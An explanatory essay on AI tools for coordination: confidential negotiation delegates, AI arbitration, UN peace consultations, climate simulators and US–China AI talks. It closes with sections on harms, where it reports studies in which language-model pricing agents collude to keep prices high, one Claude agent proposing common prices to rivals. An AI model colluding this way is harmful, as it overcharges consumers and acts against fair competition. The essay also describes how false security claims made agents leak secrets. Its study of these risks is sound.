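No sealed computer can guarantee that the data it receives is true. The prototype can certify which file the auditor read, so the supplier can't swap it later. But if the supplier keeps two sets of books and submits the flattering one, the system will certify a false answer. Bank statements, tax filings and interviews with workers would make the fraud harder, since the supplier would have to falsify all of them consistently. States trying to check one another's AI projects would face the same problem, with more skilled opponents.

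### Showing an invention without giving it away

Sometimes people need to protect a secret before they have made any promise. An inventor can't sell an idea without describing it, but once an investor has heard it, he has little reason to pay. Suppose the invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 if the inventor develops it alone. If she fears theft, she will say nothing, and they will lose a joint gain of 60.

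*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an inventor and an investor each send an AI delegate into a trusted execution environment. The inventor's delegate explains everything, and the investor's delegate judges what the idea is worth. If they agree on a price, the system releases the invention and the payment together. Otherwise it deletes the whole conversation, whereas a human negotiator could not erase what he had learned. If the delegates split the joint gain equally, the inventor receives 70 and the investor keeps 30. A spending limit protects the investor if his delegate overestimates the idea.

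The hardware only has to make theft unprofitable, and the builder's condition applies here too. Suppose one company operates the secure computer. If it breaks in, it has a 25 per cent chance of being caught, in which case it loses 40 and the secret. The company has no reason to steal a secret worth less than about 13. If the designers split the secret so that three operators would have to conspire, each thief gets only a third of the value and adds another chance that the group is caught. If those chances are independent, theft is unprofitable for any secret worth less than about 164. The paper is theoretical and doesn't report a trial. Two of its authors work for an investment firm.

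The delegates also have to recognise when they are safe, but an AI agent can't inspect the computer it runs on, so it depends on the information the system provides. In an earlier test with the board game Diplomacy, AI players who could negotiate under these rules formed fewer and weaker alliances than those who negotiated normally. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, suspected that the agents did not believe, or did not understand, that their secrets were protected.

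In 2,000 trials, ten language models acting for an inventor answered an investor's question. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed.

| What the inventor's agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not secure | 0.30 |
| The environment is secure | 0.45 |
| It is secure, and a security check passed | 0.47 |
| It is secure, but the security check failed | 0.09 |

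All ten models became more guarded after a failed check, but their responses to a successful one varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed far more than when it had only been told that the environment was secure, while GPT-4o, an older model, revealed far less. On average, the claim of security alone accounted for most of the increase in what the models revealed, so a dishonest investor could learn a good deal by falsely claiming that the computer was secure.

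The trials used no real secure hardware, and an agent may hold something back in its first reply for tactical reasons. Still, an inventor would be unwise to let her delegate judge whether the environment is real. She could have ordinary software verify the attestation before she gives the delegate the secret. That would protect her from a fake environment, but it would not make an overcautious delegate speak freely in a real one.

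### Letting watchdogs look inside institutions

A supplier that wants a contract has a reason to cooperate with an auditor, but a public body accused of wrongdoing may not. In Forethought's most ambitious version of structured transparency, institutions would continuously deposit their records in a system that no human can browse. An AI would check each record against public statements as it arrived, and the public might see summaries that revealed nothing confidential.

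The Horizon scandal shows why it matters which records an AI uses. The Post Office's software wrongly reported money missing from branches, so an AI that relied on its figures would have repeated the accusation. To catch the error, the AI would have needed to compare the engineers' fault reports with what the Post Office told the courts.

False alarms are a bigger problem at this scale. An AI that wrongly flags one record in 1,000 would produce 1,000 false alarms from a million records. A minister could use them to embarrass a department that makes no more mistakes than any other. Forethought suggests that people the system flags should be able to submit further evidence before anything becomes public.

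Developers could first try a tool on records from old cases in which the truth has since come out, such as the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron. This would show whether the tool finds known frauds and how many innocent emails it flags. Early on, the tool could also help a US inspector general, who already has access to an agency's files, check whether the agency had good legal grounds for withholding documents from the public. Neither use would show how well the tool copes with officials who know about it and write their records accordingly.

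### When somebody breaks the deal

Detecting a broken promise deters nobody if pursuing a claim costs the victim more than it is worth. Suppose a builder owes a customer 2,000, and the customer has an 80 per cent chance of winning. Her claim is worth 1,600 on average, so she will drop it if it costs 3,000 to pursue. The builder knows this, so he expects no penalty for refusing to pay. If a claim cost 500, she could credibly threaten to bring one, and he might pay without a dispute.

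Unlike a mediator's suggestion, an arbitrator's decision binds both sides. That makes arbitration a stronger support for promises, and makes mistakes more serious.

The best-known AI tool for settling disputes cheaply is the AI arbitrator that the American Arbitration Association, a leading US arbitration provider, opened in November 2025 (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). It handles only construction disputes between two parties who rely on documents and call no live witnesses, and both must agree to use it.

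The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator helps a human arbitrator decide cases. According to *AI Arbitrator*, the association's web page for possible users, each side submits its arguments and evidence, and the AI summarises them. The parties correct the summaries and comment on an overview of the case. The AI then analyses the main issues for the human arbitrator, who can edit the analysis. It also drafts a decision, called an award, which the arbitrator revises and issues. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that people often feel an arbitrator has misunderstood their case, and the chance to correct a summary may reassure them.

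But the parties never see the draft award or the AI's analysis of the issues, so they can't tell whether the human arbitrator reconsidered the whole case or made only minor edits to the draft.

### Few cases and an early claim of savings

Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not produced an award by March 2026. The law firm attributes this partly to the need for both sides to consent. Once a dispute has begun, whoever benefits from delay has little reason to agree to a faster process. Companies could write the tool into their contracts beforehand, but disputes under those contracts would take time to arise.

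The American Arbitration Association claims that its AI Arbitrator saves 20 to 25 per cent of the time and at least 35 per cent of the cost. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to early testing. In February 2026 the association gave a different estimate of the time saved, a fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, or 40 to 50 per cent. No awards had been issued by March, so all these figures must have come from tests or projections.

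Even if the savings are real, they may be too small for the people who most need cheap arbitration. A 45 per cent saving would cut the customer's costs from 3,000 to 1,650, still slightly more than her claim is worth. Most of the remaining expense may be human work, including the arbitrator's review, which is also the main safeguard.

The association has a cheaper product, the Resolution Simulator, which gives a non-binding prediction of the outcome from one side's documents. It might persuade someone with a weak case to settle. But if the customer and the builder each submit only their own version of events, both could receive encouraging forecasts, which might make them less willing to settle. A forecast based on both sides' documents would be a better guide.

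### Would a court enforce the decision?

Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, American courts normally enforce arbitration agreements as written. But Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) quotes law professor Amy Schmitz, who questions whether a court would enforce an award that no human had approved. The association's human arbitrator therefore serves a legal purpose as well as a practical one.

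An early lawsuit, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, left the question open. A consumer accused a human arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his case, but a federal court in California dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, partly because too little money was at stake. In January 2026 the California Senate passed a bill that would forbid arbitrators to delegate their decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the Assembly. David Horton, another law professor, told Bloomberg Government that a complete state ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with federal law.

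Courts can overturn an arbitration award if the arbitrator was biased, behaved improperly or exceeded their powers, but they generally can't re-examine the reasoning. Horton doubts that even a legal citation invented by an AI would be enough on its own to overturn an award. Someone who loses because of a mistake may therefore have no remedy, so accuracy matters more in arbitration than in a lower court whose decisions people can appeal.

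### The missing test of accuracy

The association's web page advertises speed and cost but gives no figures for accuracy or consistency. The association trained the AI on past construction awards, with corrections from human experts. This could make decisions more predictable, but the AI could also learn any bias that past arbitrators shared. Quinn Emanuel reports doubts about whether software can judge a witness's credibility, which will matter more if the association extends the tool to cases with live witnesses.

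Forethought suggests running an AI arbitrator alongside ordinary arbitration, giving it the same evidence but no influence on the result. Researchers could then compare its decisions with the human arbitrator's. They would also need a second human to decide each case independently, because experienced arbitrators disagree. If the two humans reach the same result in 80 of 100 cases, an AI that agrees with one of them in 78 is doing about as well as another human arbitrator would. Running each case through the AI several times would show whether it makes similar awards when given the same evidence.

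Human review needs a separate test, because if arbitrators rarely change the AI's drafts, the drafts may be good or the arbitrators may be deferring to them. Researchers could insert serious errors into some practice cases and count how many the reviewers catch. The association expects to expand eventually to consumer and employment disputes, where one side often writes the contract and the other has little choice but to sign it. A worker in that position would have more reason than a construction company to ask for the test results first.

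## Have these tools worked on war, climate or the race to build AI?

The UN has used AI to consult people living through wars, but there is little sign that this has changed what the people fighting will accept. The stakes are much higher than in a commercial dispute, where a construction company that dislikes an AI arbitrator can go back to a human one and lose little. People can die if a peace process goes wrong or fails to produce an agreement. Forethought and the Cooperative AI Foundation hope that AI tools will eventually help with problems on this scale.

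### Asking Yemenis and Libyans what they want

In June 2020 the UN envoy's office for Yemen (OSESGY) consulted Yemenis online about ending the country's civil war. OSESGY's *UN Special Envoy's office for Yemen concludes first online mass consultations* (2020) describes three hours of live discussion over two days with more than 500 Yemenis. They discussed a nationwide ceasefire, the future of the political talks, and urgent economic and humanitarian measures. Participants came from political parties, women's networks, youth groups, the media and civil society, according to Operation 1325's *Mass Consultations in Yemen* (2020). The number is higher, at more than 650, mostly from civil society, in the UN account in InsuranceNewsNet's *Concerns and hopes of Yemenis at heart of UN plans*. The envoy's office also asked Yemeni groups about the terms of a draft declaration it was negotiating with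 the warring parties.

According to OSESGY, the software lets one person hold a live conversation with up to 1,000 others. *Faster Peace via Inclusivity* (Bilich, Masood and colleagues, 2023) describes a method of this kind, which the company Remesh developed with the UN to give mediators a population's views within about an hour. As in Polis, participants vote on only some of one another's answers, and a model estimates the missing votes. If 1,000 people each write one answer and vote on ten, the model has to estimate about 99 per cent of the votes. The method therefore also calculates the uncertainty in each result, so that a mediator is less likely to present a guess to a government as the will of its people.

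The UN mission in Libya (UNSMIL) used the same approach. In October 2020, two days before the youth part of the peace talks began, about 1,000 Libyans aged 18 to 30 took part in a two-hour dialogue. In January 2021, after a committee from the main talks had met in Geneva, acting envoy Stephanie Williams joined an online chat with another 1,000 Libyans. UNSMIL's *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021) reports that over 70 per cent approved of the committee's results. Participants also feared that somebody would obstruct those results, according to the mission's report, carried in Libya Herald's *Libyans fear obstructive status quo* (2021). Arab News' *Libyan election hopefuls told they hold nation's future in their hands* reports Williams as later saying publicly that most participants in the dialogue wanted national elections and an end to the long transition.

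But two months before the January dialogue, Williams had already announced that the people at the talks had agreed to hold the election on 24 December 2021 (UNSMIL, *Near verbatim transcript of ASRSG Stephanie Williams virtual press conference*, 2020). The dialogue may have given her more leverage to hold them to that date, but the election did not take place then.

Participants in the talks were also more wary of the technology than the public was. They raised concerns when the mission considered digital surveys to help them decide how to select a new government, and Williams promised a method that would be both transparent and confidential, according to UNSMIL (2020). Negotiators have more to lose than citizens in an online chat because their answers may reveal their bargaining positions.

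Weeks before the Yemen consultation, the UN's envoy, Martin Griffiths, said in a statement to the UN Security Council (2020) that a workable plan for peace existed, but that the decision lay with "those with arms and power". Suppose a commander gains 10 a month from the war, through checkpoints and smuggling, and would gain 6 a month from peace. Learning that most people want peace won't change his choice unless they can punish him for ignoring them. If he would lose recruits and donations worth 5 a month, the war would be worth only 5 to him and he should prefer peace. A consultation could help the public put pressure on him by making its opinion hard to deny, but the software can't apply that pressure itself.

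There is no sign that an online discussion in 2020 brought about Yemen's 2022 truce. Brandeis University's *Understanding Yemen* describes military mobilisation and faltering talks over access to the city of Taiz during the truce, and a rapidly shrinking chance of a national ceasefire.

### Helping the mediators

A tool might do more by helping mediators with the talks themselves. *Supporting peace negotiations in the Yemen war through machine learning* (2022) notes that researchers have paid more attention to including the public than to the structured negotiations between conflict parties. An earlier project, Mediating Machines, explored software that breaks down each side's reasoning, but nobody had tested such analysis on first-hand records of peace talks. Such software might help a mediator notice that one side has stopped repeating a demand, but the mediator would still have to find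 out why, and whether that side was ready to concede.

More recent projects have again concentrated on inclusion. CMI, a Finnish peace organisation, says in *Amplifying youth voices in conflict zones* (2025) that AI tools improved participation in Yemen, but it was assessing its own work. OSESGY (2026) describes how the envoy's office brought Yemenis from five areas to the Paris AI summit in February 2025 to discuss digital threats and a more inclusive peace process. The Israelis and Palestinians in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* were peacebuilders, who were presumably more willing than most to talk to the other side.

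AI may suit some kinds of mediation better than others. In an interview in ICIP's *Peace in the Digital Age* (2025), Williams recalls that her mission could not get media figures from opposing sides in Libya into the same room because the fighting was too intense. The Habermas Machine would avoid this problem because its users never meet, but it depends on them answering sincerely, which is hard to expect during a war.

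### Climate talks in a simulator

Climate change is a public-goods problem between countries, and there is no world government to make them keep their promises. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2022) introduced RICE-N, a simulator for studying this problem. It models the climate and the economy together and divides the world into regions. AI agents learn by trial and error to do as well as they can for their own regions. The researchers invited others to design rules for negotiations and agreements, and to test in the simulator how those rules would affect economic growth and temperature.

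A simulator like this could test an agreement that links climate to trade. Suppose cutting emissions costs a country 10 and brings it benefits of only 3, because most of the benefit goes elsewhere. The country then loses 7 by joining an agreement to cut emissions. If members put tariffs on outsiders that would cost this country 8, it does better by joining. But tariffs also cost the countries that impose them, so members might not carry out the threat. A simulation could search for a tariff that is high enough to make outsiders join and that members would still be willing to impose.

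The result would depend on how well the agents represent governments. An agent trained to maximise a region's long-term welfare doesn't have to win an election next year or placate coal miners. As with the AI Economist's tax rates, no real parliament might be willing to pass the policy that works best in the simulation.

There is no well-known case of governments using such a simulator to settle anything in UN climate talks. The Seoul citizens' assembly on climate policy is closer to practical use, but it consulted citizens of only one country. The main international obstacle is that countries disagree about who should pay and can't easily punish those who don't. The Cooperative AI Foundation urges researchers working on a field such as climate change to involve the field's experts and the intended users from the start. Involving them would at least show whether negotiators lack good proposals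 or just the political freedom to accept them.

### Are coordination tools necessary for safe AI?

Forethought's boldest claim is that coordination tools "might be close to necessary" for a safe transition to more powerful AI systems. Its argument starts from a race between AI developers, much like the earlier one between two firms. If the developers became much better at coordinating, they could choose to be cautious, provided caution is best for them collectively. Forethought also expects that governments and companies may have to make many important decisions quickly, perhaps too quickly for ordinary diplomacy and drafting.

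The comparison with the two firms is persuasive if real developers face similar payoffs, but it shows only that they need to coordinate, which people have often done without AI. A government can impose the same safety rule on every company in its territory, so no company has to trust its rivals. States have also limited their weapons with help from human inspectors and satellites. The case for new tools is strongest where one state has to check software that another keeps secret, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what is running inside.

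In 2026 an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked for tools to control the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for other companies to do the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

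It makes sense that the companies started with evaluators. A company that lets evaluators in loses little if its rivals don't follow, but a company that slows down alone may lose its lead.

### A one-page accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). The accord is voluntary and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the process.

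None of these commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), holds every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the text names no common auditor or testing method, though the companies promised to meet regularly to set standards. If each company chooses its own auditor and test, rivals will struggle to tell a strict audit from a lenient one.

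The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that, after a White House meeting on 3 December, the companies in the accord agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. Published accounts describe executives and officials meeting in person and don't mention any AI mediator, delegate or confidential auditor.

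### Washington and Beijing

In late September the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel to warn each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next talks were due by November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* says that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round in September, and that the second would be on 27 November.

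Ten days before that date, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the incident channel, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other. It is unclear whether the November round settled any of this.

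Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this promise appears in no written statement. Neither government has explained how anyone would check that the other was keeping it, according to TechRadar's *Trump et Xi Jinping s'accordent*. Checking would be difficult even with full access, because an officer logged as approving a strike might have had three seconds to decide and simply followed the machine's recommendation.

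As with the accord, the reports describe talks between officials and mention no AI tool that helped them reach or check an agreement.

### Missing tools or missing will?

If both countries want restraint but can't trust each other, better tools could make a large difference. With the payoffs from the earlier race and a penalty of 4 for a side caught racing while the other restrains itself, the chance of getting caught determines how much trust each side needs.

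| Chance of catching a lone racer | Average penalty | Confidence in the rival needed to restrain |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 75% | 3 | 33% |

A tool that raised the chance of detection from 50 to 75 per cent would let two fairly suspicious governments restrain themselves. But the table applies only if both would rather restrain together than race together, and a country that expects to win the race may not. Suppose such a country gets 3.5 from a race in which it stays ahead and its rival gets 1, while joint restraint gives each of them 3. The leader would refuse joint restraint even if it could monitor its rival perfectly.

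The American government talks as if it were in this position. Bessent called the lead of US companies "our shield" and said there was "no turning back", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). The government further restricted China's access to advanced chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, told a panel that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, so it may not want to freeze the race either. The two governments also disagree about where to negotiate. Trump rejects "globalist regulation", while China's foreign ministry says it wants the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*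 (2026).

However, Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both want regulations on AI, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A country also needs a shield partly because it can't see what its rival is building, so a lack of tools may be one cause of the lack of will. Even the leader in the example might accept a wider bargain. If the rival offered a trade concession worth 1, restraint would give the leader 4 and the rival 2, and both would do better than by racing. A negotiation tool might help them find such a concession.

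As of autumn 2026, officials still had not taken the simplest steps, such as naming the staff of a hotline, defining an incident or writing down a promise, none of which requires new technology. This suggests that a lack of political will was the first obstacle to slowing AI development, and that verification would become the main one if governments seriously tried to agree on limits. A major accident could change their minds quickly, but a trustworthy verification system would take years to build, so it may be worth building one before anybody asks for it.

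### A tool with no buyer

A public-goods problem is the main reason to expect that adoption will lag where the stakes are highest, unless charities or groups of governments pay. Walmart can pay for a negotiation tool out of the savings on its own contracts. But suppose a $50 million tool would reduce the chance of a $1 trillion war by 0.1 percentage points. On average it would save the world $1 billion. If 100 countries shared that benefit equally, each would gain only $10 million, so none would buy the tool alone.

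It is also harder to prove that a peace tool works. To detect a rise in the success rate from 40 to 50 per cent, a researcher would typically need nearly 400 negotiations with the tool and as many without it. A large retailer could run that test in negotiations with its suppliers, but there are not 800 comparable civil wars. Mediators therefore have to rely on evidence from easier, unarmed disputes.

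Concerns about security and sovereignty cause further delay. A government at war may not want to type the minimum terms it would accept into a model run by a foreign company. The UN is still working on the basics of its own use of AI. According to UN CEB's *DTN Session Report* (2026), officials from across its agencies met in Valencia in May 2026 and set system-wide priorities that included a shared baseline for AI, stronger cybersecurity and governance, and a common way to assess data sovereignty and dependence on critical digital infrastructure.

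Unofficial diplomacy may be a good place to start testing these tools. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years of unofficial dialogue about AI and national security. People in such talks can explore ideas without committing their governments, so they could try an AI mediator on a mock agreement, or attack a prototype verification system to see whether it leaks information.

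## Could better coordination do harm?

A tool that helps two governments keep a promise could also help two companies agree to keep prices high. Cooperation is good for the people who cooperate, but it can harm everyone else, so societies forbid some kinds of it. Dafoe and colleagues give the examples of students who share answers in an exam and firms that agree on prices.

Suppose two ferry companies serve an island, and each passenger costs them 4 to carry. When they compete, they charge 5 and carry 100 passengers a day. If they agree to charge 8, 70 people travel, and the companies' joint daily profit rises from 100 to 280. Those 70 passengers pay 210 more in total. The 30 who stay at home lose trips that were worth, say, a total of 45 more to them than the old fares. The companies gain 180 and the passengers lose 255, so collusion costs the two groups 75 overall.

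The islanders are protected because the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 140 a day at the agreed fare, but a company that secretly cut its fare to 7 could carry all 80 people willing to pay that, and earn 240. A tool that removed the obstacles to cooperation would harm the islanders. For example, each company could leave a deposit of 110 with a neutral program, and the first to undercut the other would forfeit its deposit, so neither would gain by cheating. Confidential verification would let each company check the other's fares and sales while leaving little for a regulator to find.

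### Threats, plots and good neighbours

Dafoe and colleagues also worry about coercion, because it draws on many of the same skills as cooperation. Anyone who understands what a person wants also knows what to threaten, and a tool that makes promises believable can do the same for threats. Designers can't leave coercion out, since a contract works by penalizing whichever side breaks it. Criminals also need to trust one another, and reputation systems on the dark web already help them do so.

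Forethought also warns that a small group could use confidential tools to plot a coup. People who seize power have usually needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom could refuse or raise the alarm. If a plot needed 20 officers, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the plot would have a 36 per cent chance of staying secret. If private profiles helped the plotters choose officers who were each only 1 per cent likely to report it, that chance would rise to 82 per cent.

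AI could also reduce the number of people a plot needs. If AI systems did the work of 15 of the officers, the other five would keep the secret 77 per cent of the time, even without better selection. This second danger doesn't come from coordination tools, which might even reduce it. Many officers would refuse an illegal order if they knew their colleagues would refuse too (a stag hunt), so a safe way to find out what the others intend could help them resist.

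Automated bargaining could also do slower harm by replacing the social ties that reward decency. A builder with a good name gets more work, so she has a reason to warn a customer about a leak she wasn't hired to fix. If escrow and cheap arbitration made it safe to hire anybody, customers would have less reason to pay extra for her good name, and she would have less reason to mention the leak. Forethought raises this possibility without estimating the size of the effect. Some people would benefit, such as a newcomer to the town whom nobody yet has reason to trust.

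### Programs that learn to keep prices high

The best evidence of harm is about prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. They used a method called Q-learning, in which each program keeps a table of how much it expects to earn in the long run from each possible price, given the recent prices of all the sellers. After every round it corrects one entry:

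new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profits. If α is 0.1, δ is 0.9, the old estimate is 50, the profit is 8 and the best next estimate is 60, the new estimate is 45 + 0.1 × (8 + 54) = 51.2. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random.

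The programs learned to charge much more than they would have under competition, though somewhat less than a monopolist. Nobody instructed them to collude, and they could communicate only through prices. If one of them cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, before both gradually returned to the old level. Calvano and colleagues argue that high prices alone don't show collusion without these punishments, since prices can also be high because a program has failed to learn. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers rose, but was still substantial with three or four.

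The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. At one price change an hour, 300,000 rounds would take 34 years (although prices began to rise much earlier). Critics could reasonably doubt that a company would wait that long.

Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. The agents could see both firms' past prices and write notes to themselves. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit, without suggesting that they collude or avoid a price war. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and the same happened when the researchers later tried GPT-5.2.

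Small changes in the wording of the instructions made a large difference. When the instructions repeated that profit was what mattered, the firms' joint profits came close to a monopolist's. When they instead mentioned that lower prices usually bring more sales, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. To find out why, the researchers reset the simulation to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more, which suggests that reasoning about price wars was partly responsible for the high prices.

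### How easily does collusion break down?

A simple market with two identical agents favours collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, which were agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed patient agents to maximise profit over a long period and short-sighted agents to maximise it over a short one.

| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
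|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two agents, one with less data about its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| A patient agent and a patient, smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Prices also stayed only 2 to 8 per cent above the competitive level when a language model faced a Q-learning program, which could not interpret its signals. Pairing language models of different sizes did not protect buyers in this way, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Fish and colleagues report that their results held when firms used different pricing programs, so mixing programs may protect buyers only in some markets.

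Collusion also depends on how a company connects the model to its market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets in which sellers offer identical products and the cheapest gets every customer. Most ordinary learning programs eventually compete prices down here, but pairs of language-model agents could keep prices high if they chose a new price every round and saw the full record of their rival's prices. Prices fell towards the competitive level when the agents instead worked from summaries of past results and set odds for a range of prices, which the software then used to pick prices for many rounds.

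In some mixed pairs, one agent set a high price and the other repeatedly undercut it slightly, so customers overpaid no matter which seller they chose. Bichler and colleagues conclude that a regulator who inspects only the model and its instructions could miss the cause.

Agents that can talk may collude more openly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a report by the company Andon Labs about a simulated vending-machine business. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

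All of these results come from simulations. Airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools that use generative AI, according to Fish and colleagues, but Keppo and colleagues say such uses are too recent to have produced large-scale public data. There is no good evidence yet that language-model agents have raised prices in a real market.

### Petrol and rents

There is evidence that older pricing software weakened competition. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. Nobody published a list of the stations that used it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. Better forecasting should have helped stations without competitors too,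 so weaker competition probably explains the increase.

In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. An earlier version of the work by Assad and colleagues put the rise at 28 per cent in two-station markets where both stations adopted it, so a margin of 10 cents a litre would become about 13. The study can't show whether the programs learned to punish price cuts, as the simulated ones did.

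Many American landlords gave private data about their rents to the company RealPage, whose software then recommended rents to competing landlords. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) examined rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 and found that pricing software made landlords more responsive to the market, with lower rents in downturns and higher rents in recoveries. A statistical test in the paper also favoured a model in which landlords using the same software maximise their joint profit. In that model, doing so added an average of $25 a month to the rent of each home.

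NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs* reports a higher government estimate of $70 a month, or more than $3.8 billion nationwide in 2023. In PYMNTS, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue that the true figure could be small because a nearly full building can't take many tenants from a rival that raises its rents. The two buildings hardly compete to begin with, so they would gain little by colluding.

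Landlords might also raise rents at the same time without colluding. If shared data shows that demand in a city is growing, each landlord has its own reason to charge more. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate this effect from collusion. The distinction matters for AI tools generally, because pooling information is one of the main things they offer.

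### Small cliques and large publics

Small groups already cooperate fairly easily, so making coordination easier might help large groups more. On the island, collusion earns each ferry company an extra 90 a day and costs each of the 100 original passengers about 2.50. If organising takes 10 worth of each member's time, the companies will organise but the passengers won't. If software cuts that to 1, the companies save only 9 each, but it becomes worthwhile for the passengers to band together and hire their own boat.

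However, the passengers would still have a free-rider problem, since people who paid nothing towards the new boat would also benefit if it forced fares down. Once the passengers had found one another, they would need a way to get enough people to pay, such as the assurance contract that Forethought suggests. Cooperation between the two companies depends on far fewer participants.

Small groups also need different tools from large ones. The ferry companies know each other well but can't trust each other or write a contract that a court would enforce, so private deposits and secret checks would help them most. The passengers have nothing to hide and would gain more from tools that find allies and summarise opinions. Whether coordination technology favours the companies or the passengers therefore depends largely on which tools arrive first and how private they are.

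Early access for wealthy users could outweigh the advantage these tools give large groups. Wealthy users are likely to get expensive tools first, and may also have more capable delegates. If ten companies could coordinate their lobbying two years before their customers could organise, the companies might use that time to write rules that last for decades.

Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large gains in cooperative ability tend to make people better off overall if those gains are widely shared. They argue first that cooperation directly benefits those who take part, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that will often be smaller. They also expect improvements in coercion to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train harder end up about evenly matched. Finally, they note that larger cooperative groups, from multicellular organisms to modern states, have generally done better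 than small parasitic ones.

The ferry example shows that the side effect can be larger than the intended effect. The chess argument works only when both players can train, and two sides with better weapons may do each other more damage if deterrence fails. The historical evidence is also mixed, because some large and successful groups were empires that grew by conquest. The hypothesis is most plausible where its condition holds and nearly everyone has the tools.

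### Should anyone speed this up?

Forethought supports developing "defence-favoured" coordination tools, which help people protect themselves more than they help others exploit them, rather than speeding up every kind of coordination technology. It argues that useful tools are close to inevitable, so careful people should start early and influence which versions appear and how widely they spread. Better coordination could also help the public act against cartels and coups. Some uses seem safe enough to support already, such as facilitation that everyone can inspect, or software that finds loopholes in charters, provided it is widely available.

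The claim that these tools are inevitable is convincing for negotiation software, because companies will pay for it. It is weaker for tools that would let citizens check public institutions. The better argument for funding those tools is that nobody may build them otherwise.

Even careful research can speed up harmful uses more than the defenses against them. Suppose research on private negotiation gives cartels a working tool two years sooner but gives regulators a way to detect it only one year sooner. Cartels would have an extra year to use the tool undetected, and the public would be worse off. Developers who publish a secure negotiation system can't choose who copies it. Favoring open tools keeps a few people from having them to themselves, but it doesn't solve this problem.

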